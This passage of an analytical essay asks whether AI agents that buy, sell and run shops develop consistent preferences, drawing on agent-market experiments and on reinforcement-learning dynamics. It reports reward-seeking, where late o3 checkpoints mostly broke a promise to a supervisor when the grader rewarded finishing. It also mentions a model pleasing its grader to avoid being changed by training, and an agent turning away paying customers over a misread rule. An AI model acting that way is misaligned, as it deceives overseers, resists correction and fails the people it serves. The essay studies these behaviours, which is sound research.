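Nobody loses money when a model gives conflicting answers to a questionnaire, but several companies and research groups have let AI agents buy, sell and haggle, sometimes with real money. In some experiments, the agents traded on behalf of people with budgets. In others, the organisers gave an agent its own balance and told it to make a profit, which makes the agent look much more like the trader in the money-pump argument.

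### One bike at two prices

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market, run in December 2025, in which AI agents traded the belongings of 69 of the company's employees. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices, and the answers shaped their agent's instructions. Each employee had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings and haggled on Slack, the company's chat system, and closed deals without asking anyone for approval.

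Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, with the same people and belongings. In two of the markets, Claude Opus 4.5, its leading model at the time, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later met to swap the goods.

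The last column of this table gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good.

| | Opus compared with Haiku | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.1% |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | 3.0% |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | 1.5% |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 5.7% |

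The median price was $12, so a difference of a couple of dollars matters. The average employee took part in about five deals in the real market, and would be about $13 worse off over five deals with Haiku's prices instead of Opus's. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold the same bike for the same seller to the same buyer for $65.

The $27 that the seller lost by having Haiku went to the buyer, so together they were no poorer. But missing a deal that would have suited both sides leaves both worse off. Neither market with Haiku in it was real, so nobody actually lost money by having the weaker agent. Anthropic warns that Opus may have been better at finding good opportunities, in which case the price differences overstate how much better it bargained.

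These losses come from weak ability, so making Haiku more consistent wouldn't remove them. An agent that always gave up $2.45 more than Opus, whoever it represented, would have coherent preferences but still be a poor negotiator. A better check for inconsistency would be to compare prices for the same items in the two all-Opus markets, which had the same model, people and instructions. Some differences would still come from luck, because the system chose at random which agent could act next.

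An agent that lacks information can also appear to have bad preferences. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. It had judged his taste well but presumably didn't know he had one.

### What the participants noticed

Before revealing which market was real, Anthropic showed the employees what their agents had bought and sold in all four and asked them to rank the results. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their result with Opus and 11 preferred their result with Haiku. That difference could be chance, although a survey of 28 people could easily miss a moderate preference. People rated their deals 0.2 points higher with Opus on a seven-point scale, but this could also be chance.

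They also rated the fairness of each deal, from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). The averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. These averages are weaker evidence than they look, because if the two ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller, complaints from people who bought through Haiku would cancel out those from people who sold through it.

The employees had much more information than an ordinary customer, who sees only one result. Someone whose bike sold for $38 in one market and $65 in another could see both prices. But the employees couldn't trace the difference to the agent, because Anthropic didn't tell them which model had represented them in which market. To find the typical loss, the researchers had to match the same items across markets and average over many sales.

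The results differed in many ways, which probably didn't help. Shahidi and colleagues point out that someone selling a house mostly cares about price and speed, while a buyer may care about dozens of things, such as schools and commuting time. An employee comparing four piles of second-hand goods had a similar problem. If one pile contained a painting they loved, they might well prefer it even if they had overpaid for everything in it.

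A customer who did suspect a problem would have had no easy way to fix it. Some employees had told their agents to bargain aggressively. Their items sold for about $6 more, but almost all of that came from the higher prices they had asked for in the interview. Once Anthropic allowed for this, aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect for sellers, and they didn't get buyers lower prices either. Anthropic notes that this is in some tension with work by Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's instructions do affect how well their agents perform.

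Even a large company with its own accountants can miss a loss for months. *Amazon's $1.8m Claude blunder shows AI's runaway costs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon spent $1.8 million on a job for Claude that failed and went 860% over budget, which implies a budget of a little under $190,000. *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that nobody noticed the overspending for nearly five months. Amazon could compare its bills with a budget, whereas a customer who pays $2.45 too much for a lamp has no similar figure to check the price against.

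Deployers may be able to do better. Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to draw on the experience of millions of transactions, which would give every user the bargaining power of someone who trades constantly. Records of those transactions could also show customers what other people paid, if the deployer were willing to share that information.

### Bigger budgets and smaller discounts

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, found a loss that comes much closer to inconsistency. They had nine models, all now old, negotiate over electronic devices, vehicles and houses. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. The researchers used real retail prices and had a language model estimate each item's cost to the seller. Only the seller's agent knew this cost.

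They also varied how much the buyer could spend. For an item that lists at $1,000 and costs the seller $700, the five budgets would be $1,200, $1,000, $850, $700 and $560. The buyer's instructions were otherwise the same. It was told to get the lowest possible price within the budget and not to reveal the budget unless necessary.

Some of the failures were plain incompetence. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, had an over-budget rate of 11.8%, compared with 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini. As a seller, Qwen2.5-7B also accepted prices below cost more often than any other model. Weak agents also did badly against strong ones. Weaker buyers paid up to about 2% more than the price reached when both sides used DeepSeek-R1, and the weakest seller, GPT-3.5, got 14% less.

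Averaged over all the models, buyers with larger budgets got smaller discounts. The gap between the largest and smallest discounts was nearly nine percentage points, or nearly $90 on a $1,000 item.

Budget limits explain part of the gap. A buyer with $560 can't pay $900, so any deal within its budget includes a big discount. But the limits don't explain why agents with plenty of money tended to accept the seller's price as soon as it was within the budget, or why several models with the $1,200 budget sometimes paid more than the $1,000 list price. In the conversations that Zhu and colleagues examined, this often happened after the seller asked about the budget and the buyer's agent revealed it.

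In a made-up example, two customers use the same agent to buy the same laptop, and both want to pay as little as possible. The agent haggles the price down to $830 for the customer who has $850, but accepts $920 for the one who has $1,200. The richer customer has lost $90 to the seller.

These agents had instructions to get the lowest price, even though a rich person might reasonably pay $90 to avoid an afternoon of haggling. The budget was a spending limit, not an estimate of the laptop's worth. Both customers therefore had the same aim, and the agent served one of them worse. As with the item sold at $5 and bought at $7, checking each task alone can easily miss the problem. Both laptops cost less than the customer's limit, so a reviewer who checks only the budget will pass both.

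The poorer customer doesn't always do better. A very small budget may mean no deal at all, and every case of an agent overspending was at one of the three lower budgets. Overpaying by $50 may also hurt a customer who can't cover the difference more than overpaying by $90 hurts a rich one.

A deployer could reduce the richer customer's loss without changing the model, either by giving the agent a lower figure than the customer's real budget or by withholding the budget and having ordinary software block any deal that exceeds it. The next customer would get a better price, but the model would still bargain less hard whenever it was told it had money to spare.

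Newer models also respond to unequal budgets. In *SCARCE* (2026), coding agents bid against one another, and in some runs one had a larger budget. The richer agent, using GPT-5.6 Luna, bid more than the rest and won 84% of contested rounds while it had its full budget. Unequal budgets also raised average bids over time, and *SCARCE* suggests that the rich agent made the others more aggressive. If so, some of the cost of the inequality came out of the poorer agents' budgets. But a high bid can be a sensible way to win something valuable, so this isn't as clear a mistake as paying more for the same laptop.

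*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studies supply contracts, where failing to agree can be more expensive than getting a bad price. It compares AI agents with ideal negotiators, who reason perfectly from what they know and in theory would agree within two rounds whenever both sides could gain. The AI agents' model tier affected whether they closed a deal and how many rounds it took. When a worthwhile deal falls through, both principals lose, though neither receives a bill showing the loss.

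### The order of the products

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested shopping agents on a mock shop page with eight products. For each type of product, the researchers made 500 versions of the page. They shuffled the products, randomly attached labels such as "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" or a low-stock warning, and randomly changed the prices, ratings and number of reviews.

The shuffling separates an agent's product preferences from the influence of the page. If an agent picks a kettle more often when it is in the top row, the position must be the reason, because over many versions the kettles in that row are no better than the others. The biases vary by model, so the same page could steer one customer's agent towards a product and another's away from it.

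An agent's choices are less coherent when they depend on a product's position on the page than when they depend on price or ratings. An agent that switches to a cheaper kettle is doing its job. But if it chooses kettle A over kettle B when A is in the top row, and B over A when B is there, its choices don't fit any single ranking of kettles. Two customers who want the same thing could get different kettles because the shop arranged its page differently.

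The customer who gets the worse kettle bears the loss. The shop may gain, since it controls the layout and can put its most profitable products where a popular agent tends to look. A deployer could fix this fault, again without changing the model, by shuffling the products several times and buying the one the agent picks most often.

### A shop that could go bankrupt

An agent that shops for someone else has no money of its own. This was true even when an employee in Project Deal told her agent it could spend up to $5 on a gift for itself. The agent bought 19 ping-pong balls for $3, but the money came out of her budget, and she would have paid for any mistake.

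In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, put an agent called Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office. Claudius first ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic told it that it had a starting balance, that Andon Labs would charge it by the hour for physical work, and that "You go bankrupt if your money balance goes below $0". Claudius's position closely resembled that of the money-pump trader because it made a long series of trades from a single balance.

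Claudius lost money. When someone offered it $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. Customers talked it into discounts and free goods. It lost the most on metal cubes, which were popular with the staff and which it sold for less than it had paid.

Anthropic found that Claudius quoted prices without doing any research, which is why it sold a cube for less than it had paid. Such a sale can look like a conflicting valuation, but an agent that doesn't know what its stock cost will sell some of it at a loss even if its preferences are consistent.

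The discounts are better evidence of inconsistency. An employee asked why Claudius gave Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed this was an excellent point and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. The people in Chu and Chu's money-pump experiment stopped contradicting themselves after about two rounds of losing money. Claudius resumed the discounts even though its balance was falling, it had notes it could consult, and a customer had explained the mistake.

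Anthropic suspects that the cause was Claude's training as a helpful assistant. Claudius made business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. The problem comes from serving many principals with one model, because most of Claude's users value an eagerness to please that loses a shopkeeper money. Training it away could help the shop but annoy other users. A company in that position has a good reason to give the shopkeeper special instructions and leave the model unchanged.

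In the second phase, Claudius got newer models (Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5), a customer database, a better web browser and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. Instructions to check prices and delivery times before making an offer were among the most effective changes. By the end, loss-making weeks had become rare, partly because customers got tired of asking for discounts.

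Another AI agent, acting as chief executive, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it started, but refunds tripled. It also approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic points out that the chief executive and the shopkeeper ran on the same model and shared many of the same blind spots.

In Project Vend, the companies running the experiment bore the losses, and customers got cheap metal. One of those companies, Anthropic, could also retrain the model. This is unusual, and it removes the main obstacle to a loss leading to changes in the model's weights (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts). Yet Anthropic says it didn't train a model specifically to be a shopkeeper. The newer models were general upgrades. In its account of the first phase, Anthropic had mentioned rewarding good business decisions in training,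 but only as a longer-term possibility. The sums were tiny, so a company that was losing millions might choose differently.

### Other people's capital

Later experiments used larger sums, and the organisers again supplied them. In October 2025, the research company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency without human intervention, as it explains in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*. About two weeks later, four of the six had lost money. ChatGPT did worst, losing 63% of its stake, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*. The published balances differ, but those in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* add up to a total loss of $17,702.

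Some of this resembles a money pump. Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto* reports Nof1's explanation that, in early runs, the agents traded too often and took small gains that fees wiped out. A model that buys a coin, sells it and buys it again ends up with the same coin after paying three fees. But the price moves between trades, so reversing a trade may be a reasonable response to news. To show that a model had inconsistent preferences, you would need to know its forecast at each trade.

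Losing money reduced a model's influence within the contest, as it did for Bob when he kept betting too heavily on rain. A model with $4,000 left can't trade on the same scale as one with $12,000. But the loss didn't change the model itself. Nof1, which couldn't retrain ChatGPT, bore the loss instead of OpenAI, which could.

In Stockholm, Andon Labs put a Gemini-based agent called Mona in charge of a café with a budget of $21,000. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that within about a month Mona had spent over $16,000 and made $5,700 in sales. Some of the spending was for setting up the café, but it also included 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that weren't in any dish on the menu. An Andon Labs staff member suggested that Mona forgot earlier orders once they no longer fitted into the text it could read at one time.

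An agent can lose track of its orders even when it pays for them all from one account. Mona's earlier and later orders came from the same budget and served the same café, but the agent forgot the earlier ones and ordered some items again. Its duplicate orders of rubber gloves are therefore not evidence that it wanted extra gloves.

The café also shows what would happen if an agent had to earn its own computing costs. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days running the model costs at least as much as the café takes in. If the café had to pay that bill out of its sales, those days would leave nothing for coffee, wages or rent. Mona was still running the café in November, seven months after it opened.

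Andon Labs also runs a shop in San Francisco. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, its owners gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes the shop as losing money fast five months later, though patient owners can keep an unprofitable agent in business for a long time.

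### Winning by doing nothing

In the most recent experiment, three of the strongest public models each started five real businesses. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists the sales and losses of every business.

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
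| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Andon Labs supplied $1,000 for each business and that the losses don't include computing costs. Astra came first because it spent little on advertising. It also turned away paying customers, including a Santa actor it could have supplied in time, because it read a 24-hour delivery rule too literally.

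This counts against the idea that losses push agents towards coherence. An agent that refuses every trade can't be money-pumped, but it is also useless to a shop that needs paper. A developer that kept whichever model lost the least in a test like this one might get a more cautious model with the same conflicting valuations. Three days is too short to fairly test a business that needs time to find customers, so Fable's sales might earn it a better result in a longer test.

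Simulated businesses are weak evidence about coherence for the same reason, and the money in them isn't real. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* has models run an imaginary vending machine for a year and ranks them by their final bank balance. GPT-6 Astra led a recent version with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs presents this as a measure of whether models stay "coherent", which it uses to mean keeping a long project on course. A model could keep one shop on course all year and still value paper differently when it works for another.

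Profit doesn't require sensible preferences either. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* describes CEO-Bench, in which models run a simulated software company for 500 days. Most of them went broke, and a simple set of rules with no AI beat nearly all of them. A good rule can make up for a lot of bad judgement, which also helps explain why Gode and Sunder's random traders did well.

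### Whose account it really is

When an agent has its own budget, one part of the money-pump argument applies again, because all the agent's trades go through one account and somebody can add them up. Nobody could do that for Rosa, Sam and Tess, who each paid for one swap in a cycle. When Claudius sold cubes for less than it had paid, the shop's balance fell, and Anthropic could see when and why.

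The money in the account belongs to the people who funded it, and the agent's interest in it comes from its instructions. Anthropic told Claudius to make a profit, but it could have told another instance of the same model to give the money away, and then an empty account would have been a success.

Bankruptcy can close a shop run by a model, but copies of the model go on working for everyone else who uses it. Slashdot mentions a version of the vending machine that went bankrupt after *Wall Street Journal* reporters persuaded it to give away all its stock.

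Suppose a company opens 100 shops with the same model and closes every shop that runs out of money. The surviving shops may have better instructions, more useful notes, easier customers or more luck. If the company copies the survivors' instructions and notes into new shops, those shops will probably do better. This is a form of selection, and it could teach every shopkeeper to check what a cube cost before selling it. But all 100 shops started with identical weights, so closing the failures can't select between weights. The company would have to use several different models, or persuade a developer to train a new one, before the losses could affect how the model chooses for anyone outside the shops.

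## Training: whether scoring each task separately shapes preferences across tasks

Training changes a model's weights directly, whereas closing an unprofitable shop leaves the model that ran it unchanged. If losses from inconsistent choices ever make a model more consistent, they will probably do so during training. But developers usually score each task on its own, without comparing it with what the model did for anyone else.

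### What the score leaves out

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training adjusts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The grader may be a person, another model or a program that runs tests. Let *x* be a task, *a* a response and *r*(*x*, *a*) its score. Let *π*(*a* | *x*) be the probability that the model gives that response, and *p*(*x*) how often the task comes up. The developer wants weights that maximise the average score:

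*J* = Σₓ *p*(*x*) Σₐ *π*(*a* | *x*) *r*(*x*, *a*).

Each term in this sum contains only one task and one response to it, so the total doesn't depend on whether responses to different tasks are consistent with each other.

Suppose a purchasing model is trained on three tasks, each a choice between two items. The grader gives one point for buying either item within the budget.

| Task | Model 1 buys | Model 2 buys | Score for each model |
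|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | A | 1 |
| B or C | B | B | 1 |
| C or A | A | C | 1 |

Model 1's choices fit the ranking A, B, C, while Model 2's choices form a cycle, so a dealer could charge Model 2 for a series of trades that leaves it with what it started with. Both models get full marks on every task, so the training objective does not favor either.

A common training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), has the model answer the same task several times and makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. It compares each answer only with other answers to the same task. If every answer scores one point, none is above the average, and the task doesn't change the weights.

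Separate scores can still favour consistency if the grader's standard is consistent. Suppose the grader instead scores each choice by the item's value, with 10 points for A, 8 for B and 6 for C. Model 2 now loses four points whenever it chooses C over A, so training will tend to remove that choice and, with it, the cycle. Ties and mistakes the grader can't recognise would remain. If the graders represent customers with different tastes, like the two red-ball owners, the model must make conflicting choices to get the highest score.

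### Habits that spread through shared weights

Although each task is scored separately, they all train the same weights, so what a model learns from buying paper can affect how it buys ink. A habit that raises scores in many tasks could therefore spread to all of them, even if no single task rewards consistency.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show how a habit can spread when the grader isn't looking for it. They use the Price equation, which biologists developed to track how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Let *s* be 1 if a response shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let *ω* be the response's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The share of responses that show the trait then changes by

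Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*),

the covariance between showing the trait and becoming more likely. (The full equation has a second term for traits that researchers measure inside the model, because the same response can then get a different trait score after the weights change.)

Suppose 20% of a purchasing model's responses check the price at a second shop. The grader gives no points for checking, but these responses tend to score well, and a training step makes each of them 1.5 times as likely. The other 80% become 0.875 times as likely, because probabilities must add up to 1. The covariance is 0.2 × 1.5 − 0.2 = 0.1, so the habit rises from 20% to 30% of responses.

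Soubki and colleagues tried this on a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They gave it multiple-choice arithmetic questions with a hint such as "Another person suggested D", and rewarded only correct answers. The hints were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the training run. Each run had 100 steps, with 16 new questions per step and eight answers to each question.

The models then answered 512 questions, each asked with two different wrong hints. Models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. Trusting the hint had made sense during training, because a hint that is right half the time beats guessing among four options. The Price equation closely predicted how fast the habit grew.

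This supports the idea that a habit can spread without anyone rewarding it, but here the habit made the model less consistent across users. If one user suggests A and another suggests C, a model that follows hints will give them different answers to the same arithmetic problem.

Soubki and colleagues don't discuss money pumps, but their definition of a trait suggests why coherence is harder to spread than a habit. You can tell from one response whether a model checked a second shop, but whether its choice of C over A is part of a cycle depends on what it chooses in other tasks. Training can therefore spread coherence only indirectly, through habits that happen to produce it. Looking up market prices would bring a model's valuations for different customers closer together, while agreeing with whatever each customer suggests would drive them apart.

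In a simpler simulation with 512 tasks and 16 possible responses to each, Soubki and colleagues found that traits associated with good responses became more common and traits associated with bad ones became rarer. But selection can't spread a trait that no response shows.

### Why varied training might favour general strategies

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. (An environment is a type of training task with its own grader.)

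Suppose, for illustration, that a developer runs 10,000 practice attempts. If they are all in one environment, a trick that works only there can improve over all 10,000. If the developer spreads them evenly over 100 environments, each local trick gets at most 100. A strategy that works everywhere also gets 100 attempts in each environment, but it benefits from the 9,900 attempts elsewhere. If a tenth of that practice carries over, the strategy has the equivalent of 100 + 990 = 1,090 attempts in each environment.

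An earlier online post, *Physics of RL*, works through a toy version in which a model can score well either by thinking about what the grader will reward or by using skills specific to the environment. The model improves at whichever approach it uses. With only one environment, thinking about the grader becomes the main approach if it starts out more effective and the environment-specific skill improves slowly, or if the model gets better at thinking about the grader much faster. With more environments, practice at thinking about the grader carries over between them, so it can become the main approach even if it was very rare at the start. The rarer it was, the more varied the environments need to be.

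The result holds only if thinking about the grader helps on average and carries over at least as well as the local skills do. By the post's own account, some of its other assumptions are unrealistic. One is that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help a model that is also thinking about the grader. A reader pointed out that generality doesn't single out reward-seeking, because arithmetic is useful in many environments too. A purchasing model might just as easily learn to compare prices everywhere.

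Training in varied environments may not produce a single strategy if the model can tell the environments apart. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* argues that a model is more likely to learn circuits (internal mechanisms) that are simple and useful across all of its training. But it also describes models that learn to behave differently in different environments, especially when the environments are easy to distinguish. An AI agent can usually tell from its instructions which customer it is working for, so it has the information it needs to keep separate habits.

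### Later versions of o3 sided with the grader

When a grader rewards helping the user, a model optimizing for the grader's approval behaves the same way as one optimizing for the user's benefit. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a way to distinguish them. The study used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run, which aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

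They made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty; in the other copy's, these preferences are reversed. Both copies then got a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader "rewards finishing" | Broke it when the grader "rewards honesty" | Gap |
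|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was much more sensitive to what it believed about the grader. Showing this required two opposing authorities, because if the documents had described only the grader's wishes, a helpful model might reasonably have guessed that its users wanted the same thing.

The researchers also ran 14 coding tests with documents about trivial style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. During training, o3 increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an imaginary EU law. When the documents presented a conflict between two of the other authorities, its behaviour changed comparatively little over the run. To check the method, the researchers trained other models to please a particular authority and confirmed that they could tell from the tests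 which one it was.

These findings concern coding, and the released o3 had further training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), the blogger vigji reported that the same method did not replicate the effect in Olmo 3, whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Reward-seeking may therefore depend on the details of a model's training, such as its amount or variety.

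### The same aim with conflicting purchases

If a model does learn to seek reward everywhere, it always prefers a higher score to a lower one, but this doesn't give it a consistent ranking of the things it buys. Suppose two customers both value paper at $40 and ink at $50. The first customer's grader correctly gives more points for ink, but the second's has a bug and gives more points for paper. A reward-seeking agent swaps the first customer's paper for ink and the second customer's ink for paper. It gets full marks both times, but the second customer loses $10 of value.

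This could be called a coherent preference about scores, but the scores don't belong to the customers. For them, it is closer to a habit of finding out what the grader rewards and doing it in every task. How well the agent's purchases fit together depends on how consistent the graders' standards are with one another.

Even the habit may not appear in every task. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of tasks, because a model might think about graders in coding tasks and mostly try to satisfy the user in ordinary conversation. Schoen, who also worked on the study, writes online that models don't always have a single concept of "the grader", although in many environments they do reason about one and even search for its code. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) suggests a vocabulary that fits these findings.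 A cognitive pattern is a computation that influences what a model does, often only in certain contexts, and it gains or loses influence through selection. Two patterns can coexist for a long time if no context triggers both.

More worryingly, a model might please its grader to protect some other goal, for instance to stop training from changing it. That would be a preference about outcomes that extends across tasks. Højmark and colleagues deliberately use a measure that doesn't distinguish this from wanting approval for its own sake. An experiment could partly separate a lasting preference from a habit by offering a model a lower score now in return for much higher scores in later tasks. A model that cares about its total score should accept, while one that only tries to please the current grader should refuse.

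Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misbehaviour of current models as "still somewhat incoherent", although it increasingly resembles an attempt to do well in training and tests. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of such motivations, with blurry boundaries between them. For now, this seems to me more like a habit than a settled ranking of outcomes. It could still cost customers money, because a purchasing agent that has learned to satisfy graders might make sure an order passes the checks it expects, such as the budget limit, without trying very hard to get a good price.

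### Scoring tasks together

A developer who wants consistency across tasks can train for it. In consistency training, the developer takes a question *x* and a version *x*′ with an addition that shouldn't affect the answer, such as "I think it's D". The model answers the plain question, and training then makes it more likely to give the same answer, *y*, to the altered one. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

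*L* = −log *π*(*y* | *x*′).

The loss is small when the model would probably have answered *y* without the addition, and large when the addition changed its answer. Unlike the usual objective, this loss links the model's behaviour on two prompts.

In 2024, James Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo this way, using a single type of misleading addition, and tested it on nine types of bias across seven sets of questions. On tasks outside the training data, the training reduced biased reasoning from the trained type of bias by 86%. For types of bias that weren't in the training, the reduction averaged 37%. The model applied some of what it learned to other situations, as did people who had been through a money pump, but much of the effect was specific to the trained type of bias.

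The same method could teach a purchasing model to give two shops the same estimate when only the shop's name differs. It wouldn't necessarily remove a cycle. A model could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and give exactly the same answers however anyone worded the questions. To train against cycles, a developer would need a penalty that looks at three choices together. If *p*(AB) is the probability of choosing A over B, and the choices are independent, the probability of a cycle is

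*C* = *p*(AB) *p*(BC) *p*(CA) + *p*(BA) *p*(CB) *p*(AC).

*C* is 0 for Model 1, 1 for Model 2 and 0.25 for a model that tosses a coin each time. If a developer subtracted some multiple of *C* from the average score, the two models in the table would no longer tie.

The penalty is only an illustration, and a large one could favour a stupid rule over a helpful one. For example, a model that always buys whichever item comes first in the alphabet never makes circular choices, so it would avoid the penalty. The penalty would also do harm if the three choices were for customers with different tastes. Somebody has to decide which tasks need consistent choices before adding it.

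Developers make some of these decisions in their published guidance. Anthropic points out in Claude's constitution that copies of a model share the same weights, so their choices are highly correlated and consistent mistakes compound. It suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a particular message and ask which response would be the best policy for the whole group. If 1,000 people ask what an old printer is worth, this exercise gives Claude a good reason not to flatter them with a high figure. The exercise helps less when the messages differ. The customers with $850 and $1,200 budgets sent their agents different instructions, and an agent could think carefully about each group without noticing that it bargains less hard for one than for the other.

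OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, its public guidance on model behavior, said models should apply the same reasoning and standards in similar cases. The October 2026 version sets common boundaries and lets deployers and users direct the work within them, so choices can still differ widely. Neither company's guidance calls for one ranking of goods across all customers, and such a ranking would serve customers badly. The guidance also describes only what the companies want, not whether training achieves it, and the models in earlier tests often treated similar requests differently.

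### What a developer can learn from many customers

A developer with logs from many customers could find inconsistencies that no single customer could. Suppose an agent overpays by $1 on average whenever a customer mentions a large budget, while the price of a typical order varies for ordinary reasons with a standard deviation of about $10. A customer who places one order a week would need about 400 orders, or nearly eight years, before the average overpayment was twice its standard error, the usual size of the random error in an average. This assumes the customer knows the fair price.

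A developer could compare the average price in 20,000 orders from customers who mentioned a large budget with the average in 20,000 orders from customers who didn't. The standard error of the difference would be about 10 cents, so a $1 gap would be easy to detect. The developer wouldn't need to know the fair price, as long as the two groups were buying the same sorts of things.

A developer could also find cycles in the logs, like the one that went through Rosa, Sam and Tess, but couldn't tell from the logs whether the customers simply had different tastes. To check, the developer could rerun one customer's order with only the budget or the name changed. If the agent then pays a different price, the customer's taste isn't the explanation. The company that has the model can run this test easily.

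The developer may not have the logs, though. A deployer might keep its customers' orders private, and one customer's purchases may be spread across several deployers' products. A developer that finds a gap still has to decide whether to retrain the model or just ask deployers to hide the budget, and that choice will depend on whether it bears any of the cost.

### Consistent runs and inconsistent models

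People who write about AI risk disagree about whether more capable models will become coherent without this kind of deliberate effort. In one online debate, a sceptic argues that people try to become more capable by taking courses and making powerful friends, but try to become more coherent by going on long walks to think about what they really want. Training also gives a model a tangle of habits before it can reflect on them, and the sceptic sees no good evidence that greater intelligence untangles them.

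Several people replied that useful work requires coherence. An agent that has to complete thousands of steps in different fields over several months will fail if it keeps changing its goal. The more demanding the task, the more the whole process has to resemble a single agent pursuing a goal. AI companies want agents that can do long tasks, so they have good reason to train for coherence.

The sceptic found this much more plausible, but noticed that it applies to a run of the model on a task, not to the model's weights. Two instances could each run a shop coherently but value paper and ink in opposite ways, so the model's preferences would be inconsistent across tasks.

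Some participants think coherence would spread further. One imagined two ferrets operating the same robot, where one wants bagels and the other wants to argue on the internet. If they keep interfering with each other, both get less than they could, so they have a reason to agree on a joint plan. Conflicting drives in a mind might do the same. This is a good argument about a single run, where the drives act through the same agent. It is much weaker for two instances that work for unrelated shops, because neither gets in the other's way and the shops bear the losses.

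Agents might also become more consistent by correcting themselves. DragonGod's *Contra “Strong Coherence”* (2023) argues that values are context-dependent influences on decisions, in people and probably in AI systems too, and that agents with such values wouldn't choose to become maximisers of one fixed utility function. A reader agreed with much of this but expected agents to resolve the inconsistencies they notice in things they care about. They could do that without adopting a single ranking of everything. But an AI agent with many customers may not notice its inconsistencies, because an instance that buys paper for one shop doesn't see what another instance paid. Another reader argued that even an incoherent system could deliberately build a coherent successor. That could happen, but the successor would be consistent because it was designed that way, not because of any loss the first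 system suffered.

The participants also disagree about what current models want. The sceptic says that models mostly try to follow the instructions they are given, and argues that if they liked completing tasks in a more strategic way, they would try to get more tasks, which they don't. An opponent cites controlled experiments on o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, designed to rule out confusion and simple instruction-following as explanations, and concludes that the models care somewhat about what happens after the current task.

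Much of the disagreement depends on whether future models keep learning while they work. If each run starts afresh, a model can be consistent within every run and still make conflicting choices for different customers. But AI companies are trying to build systems that learn continually, and such a system might remember its choices for thousands of customers and update its weights based on them. It could then have Rosa's, Sam's and Tess's swaps in a single memory. It would still need a reason to treat their $3 as a loss worth avoiding, and a grader that checked separately whether each customer was happy might not provide one.

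## Contracts, law and incident reports: who pays in practice

A contract or a court could supply that reason by making somebody pay for losses like the $3. This would help most if the developer had to pay, because it can change the model. But developers write their own contracts, and the current ones leave most of the cost with the customer.

### What customers agree to

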